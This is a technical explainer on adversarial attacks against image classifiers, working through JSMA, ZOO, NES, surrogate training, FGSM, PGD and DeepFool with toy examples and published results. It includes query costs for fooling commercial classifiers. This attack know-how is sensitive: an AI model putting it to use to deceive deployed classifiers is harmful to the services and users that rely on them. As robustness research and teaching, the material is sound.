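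The product can be computed forward from the input or backward from the output. One forward pass carries the effect of a single input number through all the layers and gives one column of J, while one backward pass gives one row. Computing all of J therefore takes 784 forward passes or 10 backward passes for an MNIST network, and 150,528 forward passes or 1,000 backward passes for an ImageNet network with 224 × 224 colour inputs. The loss gradient takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes.

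Papernot and colleagues propagated derivatives forwards and called the result the "forward derivative", but propagating them backwards gives the same table of derivatives. JSMA's scoring rule uses only the target class's row and the sum of the other rows. The gradient of a sum takes a single backward pass, so two passes are enough for any number of classes.

### The AND network

Papernot and colleagues introduced the forward derivative with a network small enough to plot. It had two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output, and every neuron used the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on 1,000 samples to compute the logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. They rounded inputs between 0 and 1 to determine the right answer, so 0.7 AND 0.3 is 0.

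For the input (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For (1, 0.43), it outputs 0.95, but the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 rounds down, so the second input is an adversarial example. The two inputs differ by 0.06 (the paper gives 0.05). The output rises by 0.84 over that distance, an average slope of 14, whereas a straight line from 0 to 1 across the whole range would have a slope of 1.

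The example is somewhat artificial. If the training samples were just the four combinations of 0 and 1, nothing in them told the network to switch at 0.5, and its boundary near 0.4 is an error only by the rounding rule. It still illustrates well how unevenly sensitivity can be spread. With biases of zero, as in the paper, the derivative of the output F with respect to the second input is

```
F(1 − F) × [ w₃₁ h₁(1 − h₁) w₁₂ + w₃₂ h₂(1 − h₂) w₂₂ ]
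```

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden neurons' values and the w's are weights. The factor F(1 − F) is the slope of the output neuron's sigmoid. It is 0.25 when F is 0.5 and nearly zero when F is close to 0 or 1.

The paper does not print the weights, but the two published outputs allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose the weighted sum entering the output neuron rises at a steady rate as x₂ grows. It must then go from −2.09 to 2.94 between the two points, a rate of 84 per unit, which gives:

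| x₂ (with x₁ = 1) | Output | Derivative of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 0.37 | 0.11 | 8.2 |
| 0.395 | 0.50 | 21 |
| 0.43 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

The published plot has the same shape, a narrow ridge with nearly flat areas on both sides. The derivative is also small wherever either input is close to 0. Papernot and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4), and that an attacker can save effort by focusing on inputs with large derivatives.

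### Logits or probabilities?

The boundary can be close even where the derivative is small. At x₂ = 0.30, the derivative of the reconstructed output is 0.03. An attacker who extrapolated from it would expect to need a change of about 17 to raise the output to 0.5, but the input only ranges from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.095 is enough. Extrapolating from the weighted sum before the sigmoid gives the right distance, because that sum rises by 84 per unit everywhere in the reconstruction.

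Softmax has the same effect on networks with many classes. The derivative of a class's probability is

```
gradient of p_i = p_i × (gradient of Z_i − the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by probability)
```

In the three-class example, the derivative of A's probability with respect to pixel 1 is 0.50. Multiplying every logit by ten would leave all the labels unchanged but raise A's probability to 0.997. The derivative of A's logit would grow from 2 to 20, while the derivative of its probability would shrink from 0.50 to 0.05. This saturation of the softmax also caused the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found, and *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes computing gradients from the logits as a practical remedy. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) found that if an attacker keeps going after the network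 is fully confident in the wrong class, the logits continue to rise while the softmax output stays the same.

A class can also gain probability just because another class loses it. The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel sum to zero. This is why darkening pixel 1 seemed to bring C closer in the earlier example, although it can never make C the label.

For JSMA, Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits, the ten values that enter the softmax, which they call the last hidden layer. They avoided the softmax outputs because the extreme derivatives made the saliency maps less accurate. Carlini and Wagner report, after checking with Papernot's group, that the group switched to the softmax outputs when it tested its own distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner therefore call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. A network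 can resist one version and not the other, so a result for "JSMA" is hard to interpret if the version isn't given.

A single logit is not a safe guide either, because the label depends on the margin between logits, as the cat-and-dog example showed.

### Saliency maps made to explain a decision

Papernot and colleagues took the idea of a saliency map from research on explaining what networks do. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to see which parts of a photograph support the label a network gives it. They used one backward pass to compute the gradient of that label's score with respect to the pixels, took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three gradient values at each pixel. The result is a greyscale picture in which the brightest pixels have the most influence on the score.

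They expected those pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The method's top-five error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which is a good result for a network trained only on image labels.

Simonyan and colleagues also describe the map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, which is close to what an attacker wants to know. But an attacker also needs the sign of each pixel's effect, to know whether to brighten or darken the pixel, and its effect on competing classes. An explanatory map omits both. In the three-class example, the explanatory map for A is (2, 1, 0, 0), which gives pixel 4 a value of zero. For an attacker who wants C, pixel 4 is one of the two best pixels to change, because brightening it raises only C's logit.

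Explanatory maps and attacks also use logits for different reasons. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to illustrate what a network had learned about a class, they maximised the class's raw score, or logit, because its softmax probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. Maximising the probability instead produced less clear images. An attacker can accept a rise in probability that comes from lowering other classes' scores, and avoids softmax mainly because its derivatives can vanish.

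### Estimating derivatives from queries

An attacker who can't see the network's parameters can't run a backward pass. If the model returns scores, the attacker can still measure each derivative by changing an input slightly and looking at the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on the standard two-sided formula:

```
derivative for input i ≈ [ f(x + h in input i) − f(x − h in input i) ] / 2h
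```

They set h to 0.0001 and took f to be a difference between log probabilities. They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network tends to give one class nearly all the probability. The logarithm also lets an attacker who sees only probabilities recover every difference between logits exactly, because the sum in the softmax formula cancels, leaving log p_A − log p_B equal to Z_A − Z_B. In the three-class example, log(0.511/0.281) is 0.6, which is 2.1 − 1.5.

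Estimating a gradient from queries takes a large number of them. An image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and each number needs two queries. One gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues avoided most of these queries by updating only 128 of the numbers at a time. They also searched for a small 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarged it to fit the image. With a limit of 1,500 rounds, the attack estimated at most 192,000 derivatives per image, using at most 384,000 queries. It made the network misclassify 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the network, succeeded on all of them with perturbations about a third as large.

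A cheaper approach changes all the inputs at once, in random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). They draw a list u of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per input, and query the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, is the slope in the direction u. Multiplying u by this slope and averaging over n such directions gives the estimate:

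```
gradient ≈ (1/n) × sum over k of [ f(x + σu_k) − f(x − σu_k) ] / 2σ × u_k
```

The average approximates the true gradient g because each slope is approximately u·g. Each product (u·g)u is g plus a random error, and the errors cancel over many draws.

The four-pixel example can be worked by hand if the entries of each direction u are ±1 instead of draws from a normal distribution. The gradient of A's logit minus B's is (2, 0, −2, 0). Along u = (1, −1, −1, 1) the slope is 4, so the first estimate is (4, −4, −4, 4), which has the right signs for pixels 1 and 3 but should be zero for the other two. Along (1, 1, −1, −1) the slope is also 4, and averaging the two estimates gives (4, 0, −4, 0), which points in exactly the same direction as the gradient. That pair was lucky, because the slope is zero along (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and an attacker who drew only those would learn nothing.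 Averaging all four estimates recovers (2, 0, −2, 0) but takes eight queries, as many as measuring the pixels one by one. The attacker saves queries by stopping early and accepting a rough estimate.

On real images, the gradient estimate is very rough. With n random directions and N input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/N) when n is much smaller than N. For 50 directions on Inception v3, the cosine is 0.014, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A single random direction would typically give 0.002. The estimate's small advantage over a single random direction adds up over many steps.

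Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes and an L∞ budget of 0.05. They used 1,000 images for the first two rows below and 100 for the last. The cost column is based on the price they quote for a commercial image classifier, $2.40 per thousand queries after 2,500 free ones.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
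| all class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| the top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| the top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

When the model returns all its class probabilities, a complete targeted attack takes about 2% of the queries that estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel would take. When the model returns only a label, there is no score to differentiate, so the attacker constructs one by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label. This score varies smoothly, but computing each value takes many queries.

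*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the random-direction estimator as still widely used. Later methods reduce the number of queries by reusing information from earlier estimates. According to *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), the Bandits attack does this and also assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

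In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1% with 720 queries per image. They adapted six query methods, including NES and Bandits, to change an image's compressed representation inside a generative model instead of its pixels. Their attack has an easier task than the earlier one that took 11,550 queries, because it accepts any wrong label and has no limit on how far the pixels may change. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write that the most efficient score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, but their main example, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient.

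All of these estimates depend on accurate scores. In the three-class example, moving pixel 1 up and down by 0.0001 changes A's probability by only 0.0001 in total, so a service that rounds probabilities to three decimals would usually return the same number twice. The pixel change is also only about 1/39 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so it would be lost if the service accepted only such files. Larger steps avoid both problems but measure the slope less precisely.

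A defender can also make scores hard to compare between queries. Dashtbani and colleagues do this by multiplying all the logits by a random factor at each query, which preserves the label. Attackers can average the scores over repeated queries, but this takes more queries. The defence has no effect on attacks that use only labels.

### Training a surrogate from the model's answers

An attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the victim and compute the surrogate's gradient by backpropagation, instead of measuring the victim's gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the victim's labels. They used the victim to label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on those labels. To get more training images, they changed each pixel of the existing images by 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of the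 surrogate's derivative for the victim's label. They then sent the new images to the victim and repeated the process.

The derivatives show where the surrogate's output changes fastest, and the victim's labels there help locate the boundaries between classes. When the new images were picked with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. Sensitivity estimation is therefore used both to choose the queries and to build the attack.

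Each round doubles the number of images, so three rounds turn 100 starting digits into 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues used this many queries to train logistic regression surrogates for digit classifiers that they had built with Amazon's and Google's online services. They then altered 10,000 test digits using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

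A third service, MetaMind, trained a neural network for the researchers. They built one surrogate from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, doubling the set six times for 6,400 queries. Of the digits altered using this surrogate, 78.72% fooled MetaMind's network. Starting with 150 digits from the MNIST test set raised the rate to 84.24%, and the same doubling gives 9,600 queries. The surrogates were mediocre classifiers, with accuracies of 67% and 81.2%, but they only had to be sensitive to roughly the same pixels as MetaMind's network.

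The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images, while ZOO and NES need new queries for every image. However, ε = 0.3 allows very large changes to the image, any wrong digit counted as a success, and a classifier of handwritten digits is easy to imitate. When Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in targeted attacks on MNIST, surrogate attacks succeeded at most 26.74% of the time and ZOO succeeded 98.9% of the time. They considered surrogates impractical for a network as large as Inception v3, because the surrogate would need a similar capacity and a lot of training data. Some later attacks combine the approaches. LeBA, for example, computes gradients on a surrogate and keeps correcting the surrogate during the attack, using the victim model's outputs.

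## How are those measurements turned into a perturbation?

A gradient lists how much each pixel matters, but the attacker still has to decide how to divide a limited amount of change among the pixels. The best division depends on the norm that limits the change. For a linear model, simple algebra gives the best division exactly, and many attacks on deep networks apply the same rules to a linear approximation of the network.

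### The best step under each norm

Suppose the attacker wants to raise a quantity, such as the loss, whose gradient is g. In a linear model, a perturbation δ raises it by g·δ, the sum of the products g_i × δ_i. The attacker looks for the perturbation of size ε that makes this sum as large as possible.

Under L∞, every pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best step changes each one by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, even where the derivative is small.

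Under L2, g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Both lengths are fixed, so g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g.

Under L1, all the pixels share one total. A unit of change spent on pixel i raises the quantity by |g_i|, so the attacker should spend everything on the pixel with the largest derivative. (If that pixel reaches black or white first, the remainder goes to the next best.)

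| Norm | Best step of size ε | Increase it causes |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε × the sign of each derivative | ε × the sum of the absolute derivatives |
| L2 | ε × g, divided by the length of g | ε × the length of g |
| L1 | ε on the pixel with the largest derivative | ε × the largest absolute derivative |

In the four-pixel example with classes A, B and C, the gradient of A's loss is about (−0.98, −0.42, 0.98, 0.42). The next table applies the three rules to this gradient. The budgets are 0.125 for L∞, 0.25 for L2 and 0.5 for L1, which are the norms of a step that changes each of the four pixels by 0.125.

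| Budget | δ | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.125 | (−0.125, −0.125, 0.125, 0.125) | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.83 | C |
| L2, 0.25 | (−0.163, −0.069, 0.163, 0.069) | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.73 | B |
| L1, 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.20 | B |

All three steps use the same gradient, but the sign step produces a different wrong label from the other two. B has the second-highest logit in the original image, but the sign step changes the label to C because it changes pixels 2 and 4, which help only C, by as much as it changes pixels 1 and 3.

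### The distance to each rival class

Dividing the increases in the first table by ε gives three measures of the gradient's size. Each is the dual norm of the one in its row, meaning the largest increase that a perturbation of size 1, measured in that row's norm, can cause. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

The dual norm gives the distance to a rival class. A perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient, so the smallest perturbation that produces a tie has size

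```
distance to class k = (Z_s − Z_k) / dual norm of (∇Z_s − ∇Z_k)
```

In the example, the margin over B is 0.6 and its gradient is (2, 0, −2, 0). The margin over C is 0.9 and its gradient is (2, 2, −2, −2).

| Norm | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 | 0.9 / 8 = 0.1125 | C |
| L2 | 0.6 / 2.83 = 0.212 | 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 | B |
| L1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 | B |

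The best L1 step changes only one pixel, so each L1 distance is also the smallest single-pixel change that works. Under both L∞ and L2, the optimal perturbation is (−0.15, 0, 0.15, 0) for B and (−0.1125, −0.1125, 0.1125, 0.1125) for C, but C's is the smaller of the two under L∞ and B's is smaller under L2.

In a linear model, the formula is exact for the nearest class if the step keeps every pixel in its valid range. For the other classes it is a lower bound, because a third class may have the highest logit when the source and target tie.

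### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method applies the L∞ rule once to a deep network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with one backward pass, keeps only the signs and changes every pixel by ε:

```
untargeted:  x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the true class)
targeted:    x − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the target class)
```

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used the targeted form with either a random target or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. In the four-pixel example, a targeted step towards C is the same as the untargeted step. A step towards B reverses the changes to pixels 2 and 4, which keeps C's score down, and succeeds once ε exceeds 0.15.

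The method is exact for logistic regression with two classes, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with more classes, one perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights.

The sign step has the greatest Euclidean length of any perturbation within an L∞ budget, because every entry is at its limit. For a 784-pixel digit and ε = 0.25, that length is 0.25 × √784 = 7, before any clipping to the valid range. In *Distillation as a Defense*, Papernot and colleagues mistakenly write that the step "effectively minimizes the Euclidian distance" between the original and the altered image. It doesn't minimise the L∞ norm either, since the attacker fixes ε in advance. Carlini and Wagner correctly describe the method as optimised for L∞ and designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

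A larger ε doesn't necessarily cause many more errors. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report that the one-step attack caused errors on 63% to 69% of images for every ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels. The linear approximation evidently stops being useful well before the end of a 32-level step.

### Why repeating the steps helps

In a curved model, the derivatives at the original image may be wrong for an image only slightly different from it. Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by d₁ and d₂, and the margin is

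```
0.15 − 2d₁ − d₂ + 30 d₁d₂
```

With an L∞ budget of 0.1, brightening both pixels by 0.1 leaves the margin unchanged at 0.15, because the last term cancels the decrease that the linear approximation predicts. The derivatives at the start are −2 and −1, so brightening either pixel appears to lower the margin, and the approximation predicts that brightening both will lower it to −0.15.

Two steps of 0.05 work better. After the first step, the margin is 0.075 and the derivatives are −0.5 and +0.5, so the second pixel should now get darker. The second step ends at d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0, where the margin is −0.05 and the label has changed. Both attacks stay within the same budget, but the two-step attack measures the sensitivities again halfway.

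In their paper on photographed adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. They changed each pixel value by one brightness level per step and clipped the result to stay within ε of the original. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 8, this gave ten steps, enough to reach the limit and still correct some changes. For a targeted attack, they used the targeted sign step in the same loop.

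Iteration matters most against a network trained to resist the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on one-step adversarial examples and compared it with an ordinary one. The table gives both networks' accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images when the attack targeted the least likely class with a budget of 8 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
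|---|---|---|
| none | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| one step | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| iterated | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The training had made the network resistant to the perturbation that a one-step attack selects, but to hardly any others within the same budget.

Some networks classified one-step adversarial examples more accurately than clean images, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The untargeted step uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its changes are so predictable that a network trained on them can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. The effect disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict.

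The choice of loss still matters in iterative attacks. On the ordinary network, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 26.4%, while the targeted attack reduced it to 1.8%. Any perturbation that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so the untargeted search must have missed many errors within its budget.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the iterated sign step as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimisation under constraints. Their version adds a random start:

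1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α along the signs of the gradient.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then optionally restart from another random point.

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under L∞, this only requires clipping each value. Under L2, when no pixel is out of range, the attacker shrinks δ to length ε without changing its direction. The attacker also usually steps along the gradient itself under L2, rather than along its signs.

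Without a random start, the search follows the same path from the original image every time, so it may always miss the same errors. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of a random start on an MNIST network that they had adversarially trained with PGD. The budget was 0.3 and each step was 0.01.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 98.8% |
| fast gradient sign | 1 | – | 95.6% |
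| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 8 levels, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Evaluating the network with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. They found that for small budgets, the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. As the budget grows, the perturbations align less with the original gradient, and some point partly against it.

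Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many points, about as far apart as random points in the budget, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would find much better solutions than PGD, though they accepted that such solutions might exist at rare, isolated points.

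This evidence covers the values of only one loss function. Croce and Hein's comparison of losses showed that an iterated attack can do better with a different one, so PGD with cross-entropy is a good search method but not the strongest possible gradient-based attack. It is still the usual reference, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

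### DeepFool

PGD searches within a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by applying the distance formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For every wrong class, compute the distance to its boundary as if the network were linear.
3. Move to the nearest of these boundaries by the shortest route.
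4. If the label is unchanged, repeat from the new image.

The search often ends exactly on a boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. The four-pixel classifier is linear, so one round is enough. Under L2, the attack moves to B with δ = (−0.153, 0, 0.153, 0), and under L∞ it moves to C.

The two-pixel example with the curved margin takes two rounds. The first moves to (0.06, 0.03), where the margin is still 0.054, and the second moves to about (0.092, 0.007), where it is negative. The total perturbation has length 0.092, but one of length 0.068 would have been enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they consider its perturbations good approximations in practice. The method usually needed fewer than three rounds on their networks.

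The DeepFool paper compares its method with the fast gradient sign method, using the smallest ε that caused 90% of images to be misclassified. It reports the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's L2 norm, and the same ratio for the L∞ norm.

| Network | DeepFool, L2 | Sign step, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | Sign step, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
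| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

On MNIST, the sign perturbation had as large an L2 norm as the image itself. Comparing the attacks under L2 is somewhat unfair to a method derived for L∞, and the gap narrows when both use L∞. The sign perturbation is still two to three times larger, partly because it uses a single ε large enough to work on nearly all images, which changes many of them more than necessary.

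DeepFool also produced slightly smaller perturbations than the 2013 method of Szegedy and co-authors, and it ran much faster. For the LeNet digit classifier, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with more than four seconds for the older method and 20 milliseconds for the sign step.

Oversized perturbations can also cause problems in training. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues briefly retrained their MNIST networks on DeepFool examples, robustness rose by about 50%, whereas retraining on sign-step examples sometimes reduced it. They suspected that large perturbations can turn one digit into another, so the network learns from wrong labels. To test this, they multiplied the DeepFool perturbations by two and three before retraining, and robustness fell as the perturbations grew.

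DeepFool is an untargeted attack, even though every round moves towards one particular class. The algorithm picks that class, can switch to another in the next round, and stops at any wrong label. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, states that DeepFool cannot be used when the attacker wants to choose the class.

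Making the attack targeted requires changing the algorithm. Labib and colleagues describe an earlier version by Gajjar and colleagues (2022), which moves towards the target's boundary until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the perturbation. A second version restarts from the altered image if it gets stuck. In one ImageNet test of Labib and colleagues' own variant, requiring 90% confidence increased the average perturbation by about 40% and the number of rounds from 23 to 29. With random targets and 95% confidence, the variant succeeded on 97% of images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 89% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

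Another successor is meant to correct DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) biases each step towards the original and restarts from random points half as far from it as the best adversarial example found so far. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the attack was weaker without the bias, even with the same number of restarts.

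### Norms between L1 and L2

The usual norms belong to a family with an exponent p. The norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p, so p = 1 gives L1, p = 2 gives L2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. For p above 1, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general rule, which changes each pixel in proportion to

```
|g_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1)
```

Suppose one pixel has twice the derivative of another. Under L∞, the rule changes both pixels by the same amount. It changes the first pixel twice as much as the second for p = 2, four times as much for p = 1.5, ten times as much for p = 1.3 and 1,024 times as much for p = 1.1. A single step therefore concentrates the change on fewer pixels as p approaches 1.

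In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether complete attacks follow this pattern. They attacked nine networks on four datasets with values of p between 1 and 2. For each combination, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level, so that the attacks were about equally effective.

Duhme and colleagues called a perturbation sparse if a few pixels carry most of the change, and measured this partly with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. A smooth perturbation is one in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, so blurring it makes little difference. Sparsity generally fell as p increased, but it had a peak near p = 1.3. Smoothness rose until p was about 1.4 and then levelled off. They conclude that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 give the best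 compromise. The best value was usually near 1.3 for convolutional networks, and often 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

The peak near 1.3 is surprising, because the one-step rule implies that sparsity should keep rising as p falls towards 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to their use of a different algorithm at exactly p = 1. But they used a single algorithm for every value from 1.01 upwards, and on adversarially trained networks its perturbations were still sparsest near 1.3, so the change of algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that an iterated attack selects different pixels in different rounds, so that many sparse steps add up to a less sparse perturbation. After adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to change nearly the whole image.

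The recommended range also depends on giving sparsity and smoothness equal importance, and the study didn't test which perturbations people notice least.

### Selecting pixels in groups

None of these norms depends on which numbers belong to the same pixel or which pixels are neighbours. Suppose the derivatives for the red, green and blue values are (3, 0, 0) in one pixel and (2, 2, 2) in another. An attacker who may change one number should choose the first pixel's red value. An attacker who may change one whole pixel, with the same limit on each colour, should choose the second pixel, because its total effect is 6 rather than 3. JSMA, which limits the number of changed inputs, also scores candidates jointly, using a saliency map for pairs of inputs.

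*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATOS, an attack whose units can be single colour values, whole pixels or square windows. ATOS optimises the location and size of the changes together, with a penalty for each unit that contains a change. The penalty acts like a squared L2 norm at first and gradually becomes a count of the changed units. The windows overlap, so scattered changes fall into many more windows than clustered ones and incur a larger penalty.

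They tested ATOS on 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet152, a large convolutional network, had classified correctly. Every untargeted attack in the table succeeded.

| Unit of selection | Pixels changed | Colour values changed |
|---|---|---|
| colour value | 131 | 141 |
| whole pixel | 98 | 256 |
| 16 × 16 window | 666 | not reported |

Choosing whole pixels reduced the number of changed pixels by a quarter but nearly doubled the number of changed values. Choosing windows changed almost seven times as many pixels but made the changes more compact. GSE, a competing group attack, changed fewer pixels (558) but spread them across more overlapping 8 × 8 windows (1,392, compared with 998 for ATOS). GSE also failed on 1.6% of the images.

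These counts come from attacks that can change a pixel's brightness by any amount, so the altered pixels may be conspicuous. When Heshmati and colleagues added a penalty on the largest change, that change (the L∞ norm) averaged 0.019, or about five brightness levels, but the whole-pixel attack then had to change 739 pixels instead of 98.

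## How does the Jacobian-based saliency map attack work, and how well?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to reach a chosen class by changing as few pixels as possible, usually by turning them fully white or fully black. Papernot and colleagues published it in 2015 as a targeted attack under the L0 norm. The attacker repeats five steps:

1. Compute the derivatives of the logits with respect to every pixel of the current image.
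2. Use them to give each pixel a score, called its saliency, for the target class t.
3. Change the highest-scoring pixel by a fixed amount θ and clip it to the valid range.
4. Drop the pixel from the search if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network outputs t, if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit Υ, or if no pixels are left to search. Otherwise, start again from the altered image.

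The attack never undoes a change, so an early mistake stays in the final image.

### The two saliency maps

For pixel i, let a_i be the derivative of the target's logit and b_i the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits. If θ is positive, so that the attack brightens pixels, the score is

```
0            if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0
a_i × |b_i|  otherwise
```

The first condition rejects pixels that would lower the target's logit if brightened (a < 0), and the second rejects pixels that would raise the sum of the other logits (b > 0). Brightening any remaining pixel raises the target's logit and lowers that sum. For a given combined size of these two effects, the product is highest when they are equal. A pixel with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9, while one with a = 5.5 and b = −0.5 scores 2.75.

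If θ is negative, the attack darkens pixels, so every effect has the opposite sign:

```
0            if a_i > 0 or b_i < 0
|a_i| × b_i  otherwise
```

Here a pixel qualifies if darkening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the others.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the version that Papernot and colleagues tested scores pixels in pairs. It adds the two pixels' a values and b values, then applies the same conditions and product to the sums. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and the other has a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first fails because it slightly raises the other logits, and the second because it slightly lowers the target's. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Pixels in larger groups could compensate for each other in the same way, but there are many more such groups to check.

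### The maps on the four-pixel example

Take the classifier with classes A, B and C again, at the image where every pixel is 0.5 and the label is A. For an attacker who wants C, the a's are C's row of the Jacobian, (0, −1, 2, 2), and the b's are the sum of the other two rows, (2, 2, 2, 0). There are six pairs:

| Pair | a | b | Brighten? | Darken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1 | 4 | no | yes, score 4 |
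| 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | no | no |
| 1, 4 | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | no | no |
| 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 3, 4 | 4 | 2 | no | no |

The brightening attack can only choose a pair with a negative b. No pair has one, so the attack stops without changing any pixels. Yet brightening pixel 4 alone by just over 0.45 would change the label to C. Scoring single pixels instead of pairs doesn't help either, because pixel 4 has b = 0, which makes its product zero.

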